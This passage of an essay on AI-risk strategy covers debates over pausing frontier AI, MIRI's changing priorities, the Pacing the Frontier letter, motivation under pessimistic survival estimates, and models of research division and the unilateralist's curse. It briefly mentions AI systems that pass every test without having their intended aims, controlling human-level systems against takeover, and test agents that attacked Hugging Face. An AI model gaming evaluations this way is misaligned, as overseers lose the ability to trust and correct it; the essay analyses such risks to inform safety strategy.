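The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more pessimistic, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that careless companies can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes careful work can make much more powerful AI safe. If careful work can't do that, Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also draws other companies into a dangerous race. Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether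 he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. The answer would show whether Amodei's opposition to a pause comes more from fear of falling behind or from his belief that AI can be safe.

### Why MIRI changed its priority

MIRI has been pessimistic for most of its history, but its priority has changed several times. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, describes the changes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk, and in 2013 it began to focus on theoretical alignment research.

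Yudkowsky gave the reasons for that choice in a 2013 conversation, which MIRI (2014) published as a transcript. He said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, so MIRI would have to do the research itself. He had little hope of handing safety results, 30 years later, to an AI project that was about to destroy the world. He thought designers would have to build safety in from the start.

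Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, agreed with Yudkowsky that technical research was the priority, though he said his expectations were more spread out and his reasons more varied. He thought nobody else was likely to make technical progress, while other groups had taken over the work on strategy and community building. He also expected technical problems to attract very able people and academics.

Their guests had doubts. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, saw a trade-off between research and persuasion. With enough technical work, developers might be able to add safety late in a project. Building it in from the start would take less technical work, but somebody would have to persuade the developers much earlier. Amodei, another guest, doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody could fully understand how some of its parts worked.

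MIRI started another research push in 2017, but by the end of 2020 Soares judged that it had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its top priorities. Bourgon gives two main reasons. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its researchers had expected. It had also gained some hope of persuading people, because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. The US Senate's majority leader, for example, had opened a forum by asking the attendees for their p(doom).

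MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the new aim as international agreements to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. Bourgon still thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan he knew of even less likely to work. His general outlook was only "a little less bleak" than the year before. In terms of the example, MIRI kept giving most of its weight to hard worlds but changed its mind about which agenda would do more good there.

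MIRI also had a fallback for governments that wouldn't agree to a halt. These governments could build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to.

One MIRI staff member disagreed, arguing in the same document that research was still MIRI's main strength over the medium and long term. This person wanted technical work that could support safety standards, and expected to achieve more by persuading company leaders and academics than by hoping for major regulation within three years. A commenter feared that MIRI would discourage people from technical research without managing to influence politics.

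Later in 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team, replying to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that MIRI had a new technical governance team and still did some alignment research, though much less than before. Soares has remained pessimistic. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026) reports that in October he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50%. He wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI, and researchers to work on specialised uses such as cancer research.

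### Tractability, neglectedness and timelines

MIRI's decisions depended on three things that a survival estimate leaves out: how much progress extra effort would bring (tractability), how little effort others are making (neglectedness), and how much time there is to do the work (timelines).

Differences in tractability can easily outweigh differences in survival estimates. A commenter on MIRI's update assumed that most problems differ in tractability by at most a factor of 100. That is only a rule of thumb, but even a factor of 10 would be larger than the difference in how much Tom and Maya should value a small project.

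Estimates of political tractability can also change within weeks. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump refused a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Alberto concluded that a slowdown wasn't going to happen. But by November Amodei could point to a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that supported outside evaluators. Neither slows AI development, but both could make it easier to check a later agreement. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's plan also includes keeping advanced chips from China, which could make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate.

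Neglectedness can reverse a choice even when a person's beliefs about AI stay the same. Suppose the values of A and B in the example describe the effect of doubling each field, and A's field has six times as many people as B's, so doubling it would take six times as many recruits. The optimist valued A at 3.5 points and B at 0.6. Dividing A's value by six gives 0.58, so an extra person would do slightly more good in B. The attendees at the 2026 summit who asked for more effort on policy than on technical research may have reasoned this way.

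Short timelines count against agendas that take a long time to produce results. In the autumn of 2023, the median MIRI researcher in an internal poll expected AGI in nine years. If a theoretical programme needs nine years, someone who shares that view should give it about a 50% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. That halves B's value to the pessimist from 3.75 to about 1.9 points, less than A's 2.5. The pessimist should then work on current models, even though she thinks we are probably in a hard world.

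A slowdown would have the opposite effect, because it would give theoretical research more time. MIRI's leaders had become pessimistic about alignment research mainly for a future in which the field gets no extra time. So a person can campaign for a halt because they think the theory is valuable but unfinished. Splitting effort between theoretical research and campaigning for a slowdown also makes more sense than it would seem from judging each separately.

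### How much to spend on survival

The possibility that AI might kill everyone isn't enough to show that nothing else is worth working on, though some people think it is. A fatal car crash would end all of a person's other plans, but people don't spend all their money on avoiding one. Fatal crashes are rare, while pessimists consider an AI catastrophe likely. That is a good reason to spend much more on preventing one, but how much more depends on what the next dollar would achieve.

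Suppose the expected value of the future is p × v, where p is the chance of survival and v is how good the future would be if humanity survived. Adding δ to the log-odds of survival increases this value by a proportion of about (1−p)δ. Work that makes a surviving civilisation better might increase it by a proportion ε. Survival work is the better choice when

(1−p)δ > ε.

For a pessimist at p = 5%, the left side is 0.95δ, and for an optimist at 95% it is 0.05δ. Relative to work on the quality of the future, survival work is therefore worth 19 times as much to the pessimist as to the optimist. The pessimist sees only a 5% chance that anyone will be around to benefit from a better future.

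Even so, the pessimist shouldn't necessarily spend everything on survival. The best projects usually get funding first, so δ falls as a field grows. Once δ is low enough, she should spend the next dollar on something else. A pessimist who thinks only a halt can prevent takeover may argue that other work is useless until one happens. But this is a claim about which agendas work, and someone with the same survival estimate could still believe that careful training or outside audits would help.

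### When one plan harms another

Choosing a mixture of agendas is harder when they interfere with each other. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters think AI companies that take the danger seriously should stop at once, whatever their competitors do, and that employees should quit and warn the public. Alexander supports working for a global pause but expects it to fail. He therefore wants to protect a fallback in which safety-minded companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safer.

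In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz restates Alexander's argument before criticising it. Many steps that make a pause more likely also lower the chance of survival if no pause happens. For example, if the most careful employees resign, their companies may become less careful. As Mowshowitz reads Alexander, SURA makes sense only under certain assumptions, such as that alignment is almost hopeless without a pause.

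Whether a campaign for a global pause improves the odds of survival depends on the chance of surviving without one. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% with a pause, and the campaign raises the chance of a pause from 10% to 15% but lowers the chance of surviving without one by 3 percentage points. The campaign then raises the overall chance of survival only if the chance of surviving without a pause was initially below 29%.

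| Chance of survival without a pause | Overall estimate before the campaign | Overall estimate after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 60.5% | −1.5 points |
| 10% | 17% | 18% | +1 point |

The two people in the table disagree only about how dangerous AI is without a pause, so one should oppose the campaign and the other should support it.

Geoffrey Irving thinks a company could pause without giving up so much. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. That would reduce the 3-point loss, perhaps enough for the person in the first row to support a pause. But the company would have to decide whether its pause had influenced anyone, and Irving warns that the evidence would be ambiguous and that companies don't usually act on ambiguous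 evidence.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate the world's AI. In both cases, people decide that they are the good guys and so should build dangerous technology before the bad guys do. If several companies reason like this, they create the race that each of them wants to win safely. The calculation's 60% chance of survival without a pause would then be too high. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his argument, and thinks anyone more confident than that about the future of AI is "totally crazy".

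### What people with different estimates agree on

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government that had 1,171 signatories at one count and more than 1,300 later. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of progress, but didn't ask for a slowdown.

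The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, differ widely in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must slow down together to survive. Others are more doubtful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned response is better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive.

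Gao and Sawyer could both sign because preparing to slow down is much cheaper than slowing down. Suppose that having the tools would add 10 points to the chance of survival if a slowdown turned out to be necessary, and that developing them costs as much as losing 0.1 points. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is more than 1% likely to be necessary should support them. Slowing down immediately might also add 10 points if it was necessary, but delay medicines and other benefits at a cost of 3 points if it wasn't. If h is the chance that it is necessary, slowing down is worthwhile when

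10h > 3(1−h), or h > 23%.

If Tom puts h at 5% and Maya puts it at 50%, both should sign the letter, but only Maya should want to slow down now.

Mowshowitz thinks the organisers chose their words with this in mind. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, he points out that they separated preparation from action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and didn't describe the threat to human existence in full. People could therefore sign without accepting any particular view of the risk, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of the signatories' survival estimates.

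Fist and Khan reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They call for "low-regret" actions, which have little downside if the risks turn out to be overblown. They say that slowing AI shouldn't be taken lightly, because it could delay new cures and other large benefits, but they still want the US to prepare in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

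People can also doubt that preparation is enough because it requires so little. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, a journalist who had long recommended building a "pause button" welcomes the letter but now calls the idea "wholly inadequate". He thinks it appealed to people mainly because nobody could object to it. He wants to stop the industry's attempt to replace human workers, whether or not anyone can make the technology safe.

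In September, Amodei went further than the letter by proposing three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The promises about evaluators are better evidence of agreement than Musk's praise, because outsiders can check whether the companies keep them.

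Outside evaluators are useful to people with very different estimates. An optimist can expect them to confirm that a company's methods work, while a pessimist can expect them to find problems the company missed or hid. Their findings would give both some evidence about who is right, and an agreement to slow down would need inspectors anyway. Mowshowitz's reply praises the commitment but reports that the companies haven't given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

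Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on other measures as well, although he is much less confident that companies can make AI safe. Both want independent audits of companies' risk assessments. They also think AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and that a federal law shouldn't stop states from regulating frontier AI more strictly. Mowshowitz suspects that a company determined to evade the audits could do so without much difficulty, so he wants stronger enforcement.

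Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about what should happen if these measures reveal a problem that nobody can fix. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the signs of a pessimistic world might be sudden and hard to spot. Amodei could answer part of the objection by saying in advance which findings from the evaluators would make Anthropic stop.

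## Whether to work as if success were likelier than you think

An estimate of humanity's chance of survival can affect how hard someone works as well as which project she chooses. Someone who puts the chance at 5% may see little point in trying, and someone who puts it at 97% may leave the work to others. Either might try harder with a different estimate, so both have a reason to want to believe a number that the evidence doesn't support.

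### The 2013 argument about MIRI's chances

In 2013 a donor comparing MIRI with other charities posted *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* on LessWrong. Shulman and Dai's exchange about AI-assisted safety research took place under that post. Most of the other discussion was about whether MIRI needed an estimate at all.

Yudkowsky's starting point was that nobody else seemed to be trying to build what he then called Friendly AI, meaning AI that is reliably good for humanity. He suggested that if this were an ordinary mathematics problem, people would expect workshops and researchers to make progress on it. Because hardly anyone was working on it, one more person could contribute more than in a crowded field.

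A commenter called Furcas replied that he didn't doubt MIRI could make progress, but he doubted it would succeed. He argued that MIRI had only one attempt and was racing people with an easier task, so getting 80% of the way would be worthless if everyone died first. Furcas was right. An extra researcher is more useful on a neglected problem, but the problem may still be unlikely to be solved in time.

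Yudkowsky then said that he didn't know how to estimate the chance of doing something that looks impossible: "We can work out what the probability of success was after we have succeeded." He accepted the name "heroic epistemology" for this attitude (epistemology is the theory of what people should believe and why). His best argument for it was that ambitious projects rarely succeed by the route their founders foresaw, so someone who gives up because one route looks hopeless won't be there when another appears. He therefore preferred to ask whether anyone had a better way to attack the hardest part of the problem. People can answer that by comparing plans, without estimating the probability that any of them will succeed.

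That works for a researcher choosing how to approach one problem, but a donor needs more, because the alternatives may have nothing to do with that problem. Shulman had just met donors who were weighing MIRI against FHI, careers advice, and a fund that would invest their money until something better came along.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, pointed out that ordinary decision theory already allows for trying things that will probably fail. People sometimes attempt something unproven mainly to find out whether it can be done, and they should then expect to drop it if it isn't working. This keeps most of what is attractive in Yudkowsky's argument and adds a reason to stop, which heroic epistemology lacked. Dai objected more sharply, worrying that Yudkowsky was justifying his course of action with a theory of knowledge he had invented himself and few people had examined.

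Yudkowsky answered that he was only reacting against people who say nobody may attempt anything great without a "hero license". He returned to the subject in *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an imaginary conversation, set in 2010, between himself and a critic named Pat Modesto.

### Who said what about needing to believe

Shulman made the more serious charge that Yudkowsky, when asked about the probabilities, had answered "I need to believe this to be motivated and do productive work". Yudkowsky replied that he would never say such a thing, even at 16. Muehlhauser didn't recall hearing it. Shulman named two meetings where he remembered it and told Yudkowsky to ask Anna Salamon, who had attended both.

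Yudkowsky emailed her and had her post her reply. She had never heard him endorse holding a false belief, but she remembered him saying several times, in words she had partly forgotten, that it would be hard to do top research while estimating a 1% chance of success. Yudkowsky had also often avoided giving probabilities and sometimes discouraged others from discussing them. Shulman then explained that he had been troubled because he asked about probability and heard about the state of mind one needs for work. He hadn't meant that Yudkowsky would openly endorse a contradiction.

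The quotation that Shulman attributed to Yudkowsky rests on Shulman's memory alone, and the milder remark about 1% rests mostly on Salamon's. She warned that she and Shulman had discussed the matter, so their accounts weren't independent. Yudkowsky said he disliked the question because it wasted time and forced him to look arrogant.

The milder remark is probably true of many researchers, but it isn't evidence about whether the chance is above 1%. Someone who can work only while the estimate stays above some level has a motive to ignore bad news, and colleagues may help them ignore it. Salamon admitted that she had been a bit afraid of disturbing Yudkowsky's motivation, and asked him to say plainly if he wanted people to keep pressing him.

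### How small a chance is worth funding

Shulman thought the argument wrongly assumed that MIRI needed a 10% chance of making the difference between survival and catastrophe to deserve money. Most laboratories working on malaria vaccines won't invent one, and most political campaigners won't swing an election, but their work can still be worthwhile. Governments had spent over $100 million on the threat from asteroids, although he put the risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about 1 in 100 million a year.

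World output was then about $80 trillion a year. Suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and count only a single year's output as the loss. The chance is worth

$80 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $800 million.

A researcher who accepts this doesn't need to convince herself of a 10% chance. Shulman thought MIRI had reduced existential risk, though by less than 10 percentage points, and was glad it existed.

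The argument is weaker for very small chances of success, because the chance of doing harm may be just as large. Dai feared that some of MIRI's research would bring AGI closer. If a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe and a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing one, the calculation gives an expected loss of $800 million. Few people can estimate these chances well enough to know which is larger.

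Yudkowsky also appealed to his record. He had set out to write the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction and use it to recruit mathematics olympiad medallists, and he felt that cautious forecasters would have dismissed the idea. Shulman replied that Yudkowsky had been just as defiant before projects that failed. He suggested having independent AI experts judge the output of MIRI's workshops. Yudkowsky thought academics were terrible judges of anything that wasn't overwhelmingly obvious, and he and Shulman never agreed on a test. The failure of MIRI's later research push fits Shulman's low estimate, but it can't refute a medium one, because a project with a 30% chance of success would also usually fail.

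### Planning inside the worlds where your work matters

A researcher who thinks success is unlikely can keep working by planning only for the worlds in which her work could help. She might reason that if companies ignore her results, nothing she does will matter, so she may as well assume they will listen.

Up to a point this is correct. A project's value is the chance that its assumptions hold, multiplied by the good it does if they hold, plus whatever it does if they don't. If it does nothing when they fail, she can forget about those worlds while designing the details. But she has to bring their probability back when she compares projects, and she often won't have made just one assumption. Suppose her plan requires five things, each with a 50% chance given the earlier ones:

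| Assumption | Share of cases left |
|---|---|
| AGI takes at least ten more years | 50% |
| Her method works on much more capable models | 25% |
| The leading company adopts it | 12.5% |
| Competitors adopt it too | 6.25% |
| No government forces them to drop it | 3.1% |

Each assumption looked reasonable when she made it, but all of them hold together in only 3% of cases. If the plan adds 20 percentage points to the chance of survival in those cases, it adds about 0.6 points overall. A dull project that needs only the first assumption, and adds 2 points when it holds, adds 1 point overall and is the better choice.

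Side effects weaken the case for the ambitious plan. Suppose it also draws attention away from other safety work and lowers the chance of survival by 1 percentage point whenever one of its assumptions fails. That happens in 97% of cases, so even counting its benefit in the other 3%, the plan lowers the overall chance of survival by about 0.3 points. She would miss this loss if she considered only the 3% of cases where every assumption holds.

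Yudkowsky, who had defended heroic epistemology in 2013, became one of the sharpest critics of this habit. In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", he warned that people who respond to an unpleasant fact with "if that's true, I'm doomed, so I'll assume it isn't" tend to do the same with the next one. He argued that if there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever", and that most people don't keep count of how many they have made.

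### Death with Dignity

Yudkowsky published the essay on April Fools' Day. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with his approval, that the title was a joke but the pessimism was sincere. Yudkowsky thought humanity had almost no chance of solving alignment, and that this made it hard to feel motivated, since even doubling the chance would leave it at roughly 0%.

*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes three ways out of that trap. People could change their psychology so that poor odds no longer discourage them, which is hard. They could change their beliefs and decide that survival is likely after all. Or they could change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposed, to raising the log-odds of survival. He called each doubling of the odds one bit of "dignity". A researcher can raise the odds even if humanity still probably loses.

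This goal ranks actions in the same order as the old one if people measure bits on the overall chance of survival, because whatever raises that chance also raises its log-odds. It can rank actions wrongly if they average the bits over different outcomes. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a gamble is equally likely to move it to 4% or to 0.1%. The overall chance becomes 2.05%, a gain of about one bit, so the gamble is worth taking. Someone who scored the two outcomes separately and averaged them would count a loss of 0.6 bits and refuse.

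Much of the essay is about what the goal rules out. Yudkowsky expected desperate schemes to do active harm, because the people who invent them tend to dismiss objections with "we're all doomed otherwise". He opposed lying to keep people calm, since good people who lie can no longer coordinate with one another. He also thought humanity's best hope was some error in his understanding of the problem, and that only people who had kept facing the facts could take advantage of it.

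One of his rules is probably too harsh. He said that if a scheme in a field like this seems 40% likely to work, its real chance is 0%, and that even one that seems certain to him has perhaps a 50% chance. People do underestimate how hard new things are, but he offered no data for how far to lower the estimates, and a person who applied the rule to every plan could not choose between a promising long shot and a hopeless one.

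In the discussion of the essay, one commenter argued that people should break ordinary ethical rules if doing so improved the odds of survival by even one part in 100,000. The reply was that most people misjudge such tiny improvements, and often misjudge whether the act helps or harms. This is a strong reason for the ban on desperate acts, and an optimist can accept it too.

The essay also advised people to pace themselves. Yudkowsky had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was near 50%, which is where a little extra effort raises that chance most under the marginal-value formula, and he had partly burned himself out. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard and thought that was acceptable.

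Not everyone found the new goal motivating. One reader said the essay had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on coping. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, was willing to assume that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds, but found the talk of dying "demotivating and depressing". The title's alternative comes from card games, where an out is a card that would rescue a losing hand, and a player with no other hope plays as if it will come. This image is more cheerful, but it is easy to imagine outs that don't exist, because nobody can count humanity's outs the way a poker player who needs a heart can count the hearts left in the deck.

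### Success without dignity

The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky's phrase in a 2023 essay, "Success without dignity". He thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grew and produced no surprising insights. The first dangerous systems might be only about as capable as people, and fairly basic precautions might be enough to control them. Developers could then use those systems to help make later ones safe.

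Karnofsky insisted that this was no reason to relax, because he thought the outcome could still go many ways, which is when extra effort helps most. His position is therefore a different estimate, and a pessimist can't adopt it just because it would be more pleasant to work under. She would have to believe that modest precautions may be enough.

"We might be fine anyway" and "the work matters" are compatible, as Shah's estimates with and without longtermists' work also showed.

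People can still use Karnofsky's message to excuse neglect, because they remember only the first half of it. Tom's 97% partly depends on thousands of people continuing to find and fix problems. If he cites it as a reason for them to stop, he undermines one of its assumptions. Before relying on a high estimate, an optimist should ask how much lower it would be if everyone who heard it worked less.

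### What psychologists have found

Psychologists have tested whether hopeful people try harder, though not on people who expect a catastrophe. In experiments published in 2015, Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore made some participants more optimistic than others about how they would do at a task, such as finding Waldo in crowded pictures. The optimistic participants persisted longer, but optimism improved their results less than other people had predicted.

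Persistence also wastes time and money when the project is bad. The economist Thomas Åstebro studied inventors who had asked a Canadian programme to assess their ideas. Of 411 ideas with the lowest grade, only five reached the market and none succeeded. When Åstebro and two colleagues surveyed inventors whom the programme had advised to stop, about half had kept spending time on their ideas and a third had kept spending money. The more optimistic ones spent more. Keith Hmieleski and Robert Baron found that, among 201 company founders, greater optimism went with slower growth in revenue and staff. Their study found only a correlation, so the optimism may not have caused the slower growth.

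Pessimism has its own dangers. Yudkowsky fears that people who see only losses ahead will turn to reckless schemes, and an experiment supports this fear, although the money in it was hypothetical. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble is worse on average, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000.

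These results apply only partly to safety research. Finding Waldo takes minutes and the searcher knows at once whether she has succeeded, while a safety researcher may never learn whether her work mattered. The experiments also changed what people expected of their own performance, which differs from an estimate of humanity's survival. A researcher can think humanity probably won't survive and still be confident of finishing her experiment by March. If hope does help people persist, she can probably get much of it from goals like that without raising her estimate of survival.

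Some people keep working despite very low estimates of success. The five MIRI staff in Bensinger's 2021 survey gave answers from 66% to 98% to his question about the risk from misalignment. But anyone who had despaired and left MIRI wouldn't have received the survey, so we can't tell from it how many people such estimates drive out.

### Keeping three things apart

A person who wants to stay both honest and productive can write down her estimate, her working assumption and her public statement separately, and allow different reasons to change each one. Maya might write this about a method for detecting deception in AI systems:

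| | What may change it | Maya's version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Evidence only | There is a 20% chance that this works on much more capable models. |
| Working assumption | Which plan does most good | I'll design my experiments as if it works, and stop if it fails on the next two models. |
| Public statement | What listeners need to know | It will probably fail, but a one-in-five chance is worth the money. |

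Maya can let her feelings about her work affect how long she works and which project she picks, but not the estimate in the first row. If a lower number would make her want to quit, she should also ask someone who doesn't depend on the project to estimate it. She should write a probability beside each working assumption, so that she can multiply the probabilities, and note what would happen to her plan if the assumption were false.

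The other two are easiest to mix up in the public statement. Another commenter in the 2013 thread, who gave MIRI about a 10% chance and supported it anyway, observed that low odds are bad for recruiting. Salamon noticed the opposite pressure, because people who claim a high chance of success look arrogant. Maya can decline to give a number in public, but if she gives one, it should be the 20%. A donor who hears "we're planning for this to work" may take it for a forecast, so Maya should say whether it is one before accepting the money.

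## How the mix of optimists and pessimists shapes a field

Maya gives her method for detecting deception a 20% chance of working on much more capable models, and she works on it anyway. A field needs some people like her, because if everyone chose the approach that looked best, nobody would try the others. Optimists and pessimists tend to choose different approaches, so a field with both usually spreads its effort more widely. The mix becomes dangerous when any one member can take a step that affects everybody, because the most optimistic member may take it even if the others object.

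### Why researchers shouldn't all back the best bet

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher imagines chemists who have two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that the first method is more likely to work, so they all use it. If the first method fails and the second would have worked, they never find the structure, even though each chose sensibly.

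In one version of his model, a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, n, but each extra person adds less:

P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)).

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 50% for the first method and 20% for the second, k is 0.1, and at most one method can succeed. The best number of chemists for the first method is then

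n = 100/2 + ln(0.5/0.2)/(2 × 0.1) ≈ 55.

| How the chemists choose | First method | Second method | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| The split that is best for the community | 55 | 45 | 70% |
| Everyone chases a prize | 73 | 27 | 69% |

The first 50 chemists give the first method almost all of its 50% chance, so most of the others do more good elsewhere. In the last row, everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize. Some chemists move to the second method because, although it is less likely to succeed, they would have fewer rivals for the prize. This competition brings the community within a percentage point of the best split.

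In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens uses a similar argument to explain why scientists give all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. The custom works well when a second discovery adds little. In AI safety, a second result that checks the first may be worth as much, because a false belief that a method works could be disastrous. A field that rewards only the first success gives researchers little reason to check it.

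Researchers can also divide the work without disagreeing. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and a field full of pessimists could agree that some of them should work on the optimists' favourite method. But stubborn disagreement often divides the work without any planning. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and geologists later accepted that continents move.

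### Agreeing too soon

Researchers can also abandon a good idea because they learn of each other's results too quickly. In 1954 a study of samples from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause of ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and were right. Kevin Zollman (2009) uses this case to show why a community benefits from some diversity.

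In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), Zollman used a computer simulation and found that a community is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results. However, more reliable communities take longer to agree.

Suppose five groups plan to test a good method, and each test has a 20% chance of making it look useless. If the first group publishes right away and the others give up when its result is bad, the field loses the method in 20% of cases. If every group finishes its own test first, all five get the wrong result in only 0.03% of cases, but the field must run five tests instead of one.

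Philosophers who have varied the settings of such simulations find that sharing less doesn't always help. The more general result, that temporary diversity helps, has held up better. The diversity has to be temporary because, as *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out, whatever keeps a community diverse can also delay its agreement on a successful theory. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman recommends either limiting what researchers learn from each other or letting them start with extreme opinions, but not both, because together they make the diversity "too stable".

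The debate about AI risk may suffer from a bad combination, since many participants start from extreme estimates, and campaigners and company researchers often discount each other's work. One researcher, who used to favour building AI before someone worse did, recalls telling several people at MIRI in early 2017 that neural networks would obviously lead to AGI by 2027. They didn't find it obvious, and the researcher took their warnings less seriously afterwards. The two sides kept their different approaches but learned less from each other than they could have.

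### Whether these models fit a problem with one chance

The chemists in Kitcher's model know a correct answer when they find one. When he extends the model to rival theories, he assumes that a theory which overcomes all its known problems is true, so the community never accepts a false one. Alignment researchers have no such guarantee. An AI system that behaves well in every test may have the aims its developers intended, or it may only have learned to pass tests. A mix of opinions is still useful, since pessimists have a reason to keep looking for flaws after optimists are satisfied, but nothing in Kitcher's model guarantees that they will find those flaws in time.

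In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) think that models like Kitcher's best suit races with a clear finish, such as the search for DNA's structure. They instead simulated open-ended research by modeling scientists as explorers of a landscape where higher ground represents more significant results. Followers, who were drawn to others' findings, did worse than scientists who ignored their colleagues. Mavericks, who avoided approaches that others had tried, did far better, and their presence made the followers more productive.

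AI safety is more like this kind of research than a race for one molecule. But the simulated scientists can always tell how good their current approach is, whereas an alignment researcher might spend years improving an approach that stops working when models become more capable.

These models also assume that a failed approach wastes only the time of the people who tried it. That is true of most AI safety research. Ten groups can test ten ideas on small AI models, and nine can fail without harming anyone. If each idea independently has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89%, although developers still have to recognise a working idea and use it.

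Research may need only one success, but in deployment a single failure can be enough to cause a catastrophe. If ten developers each release a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 65%. So a field should encourage many opinions about which ideas to test, but have shared standards for dangerous steps. The boundary between testing ideas and taking dangerous steps isn't always clear, because some safety experiments require very capable models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

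### When the most hopeful developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how well-meaning people can do harm simply because there are many of them. Each person can take a step that affects everyone, and will do so if it seems good for the world. Their estimates of its value contain random errors but are not biased towards optimism or pessimism overall. Even if the step is harmful, it happens whenever the person with the highest estimate thinks it is worthwhile.

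Suppose that releasing a system is truly worth −1 and that each developer's estimate has a standard error of 1. A developer will judge the release worthwhile only if the error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time. With N independent developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^N.

| Developers who could release it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
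| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Even if nine of ten developers correctly refuse to release a system, the tenth can still release it. That developer needn't be greedy or optimistic by temperament, as long as it has made the most optimistic error. Real developers read the same papers and use similar tests, so their errors overlap, and the true chance that at least one of the ten wrongly releases is somewhere between 16% and 82%. The profit motive raises that chance.

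A developer can correct for this without consulting the others, by asking how much it should trust its estimate if all of them had decided against release. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before a person acts on it, using a version of the model where helpful and harmful steps are equally common. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If four developers followed that rule, the chance of the harmful release would fall from 50% to 9%. A release truly worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time, because only one of them has to be convinced.

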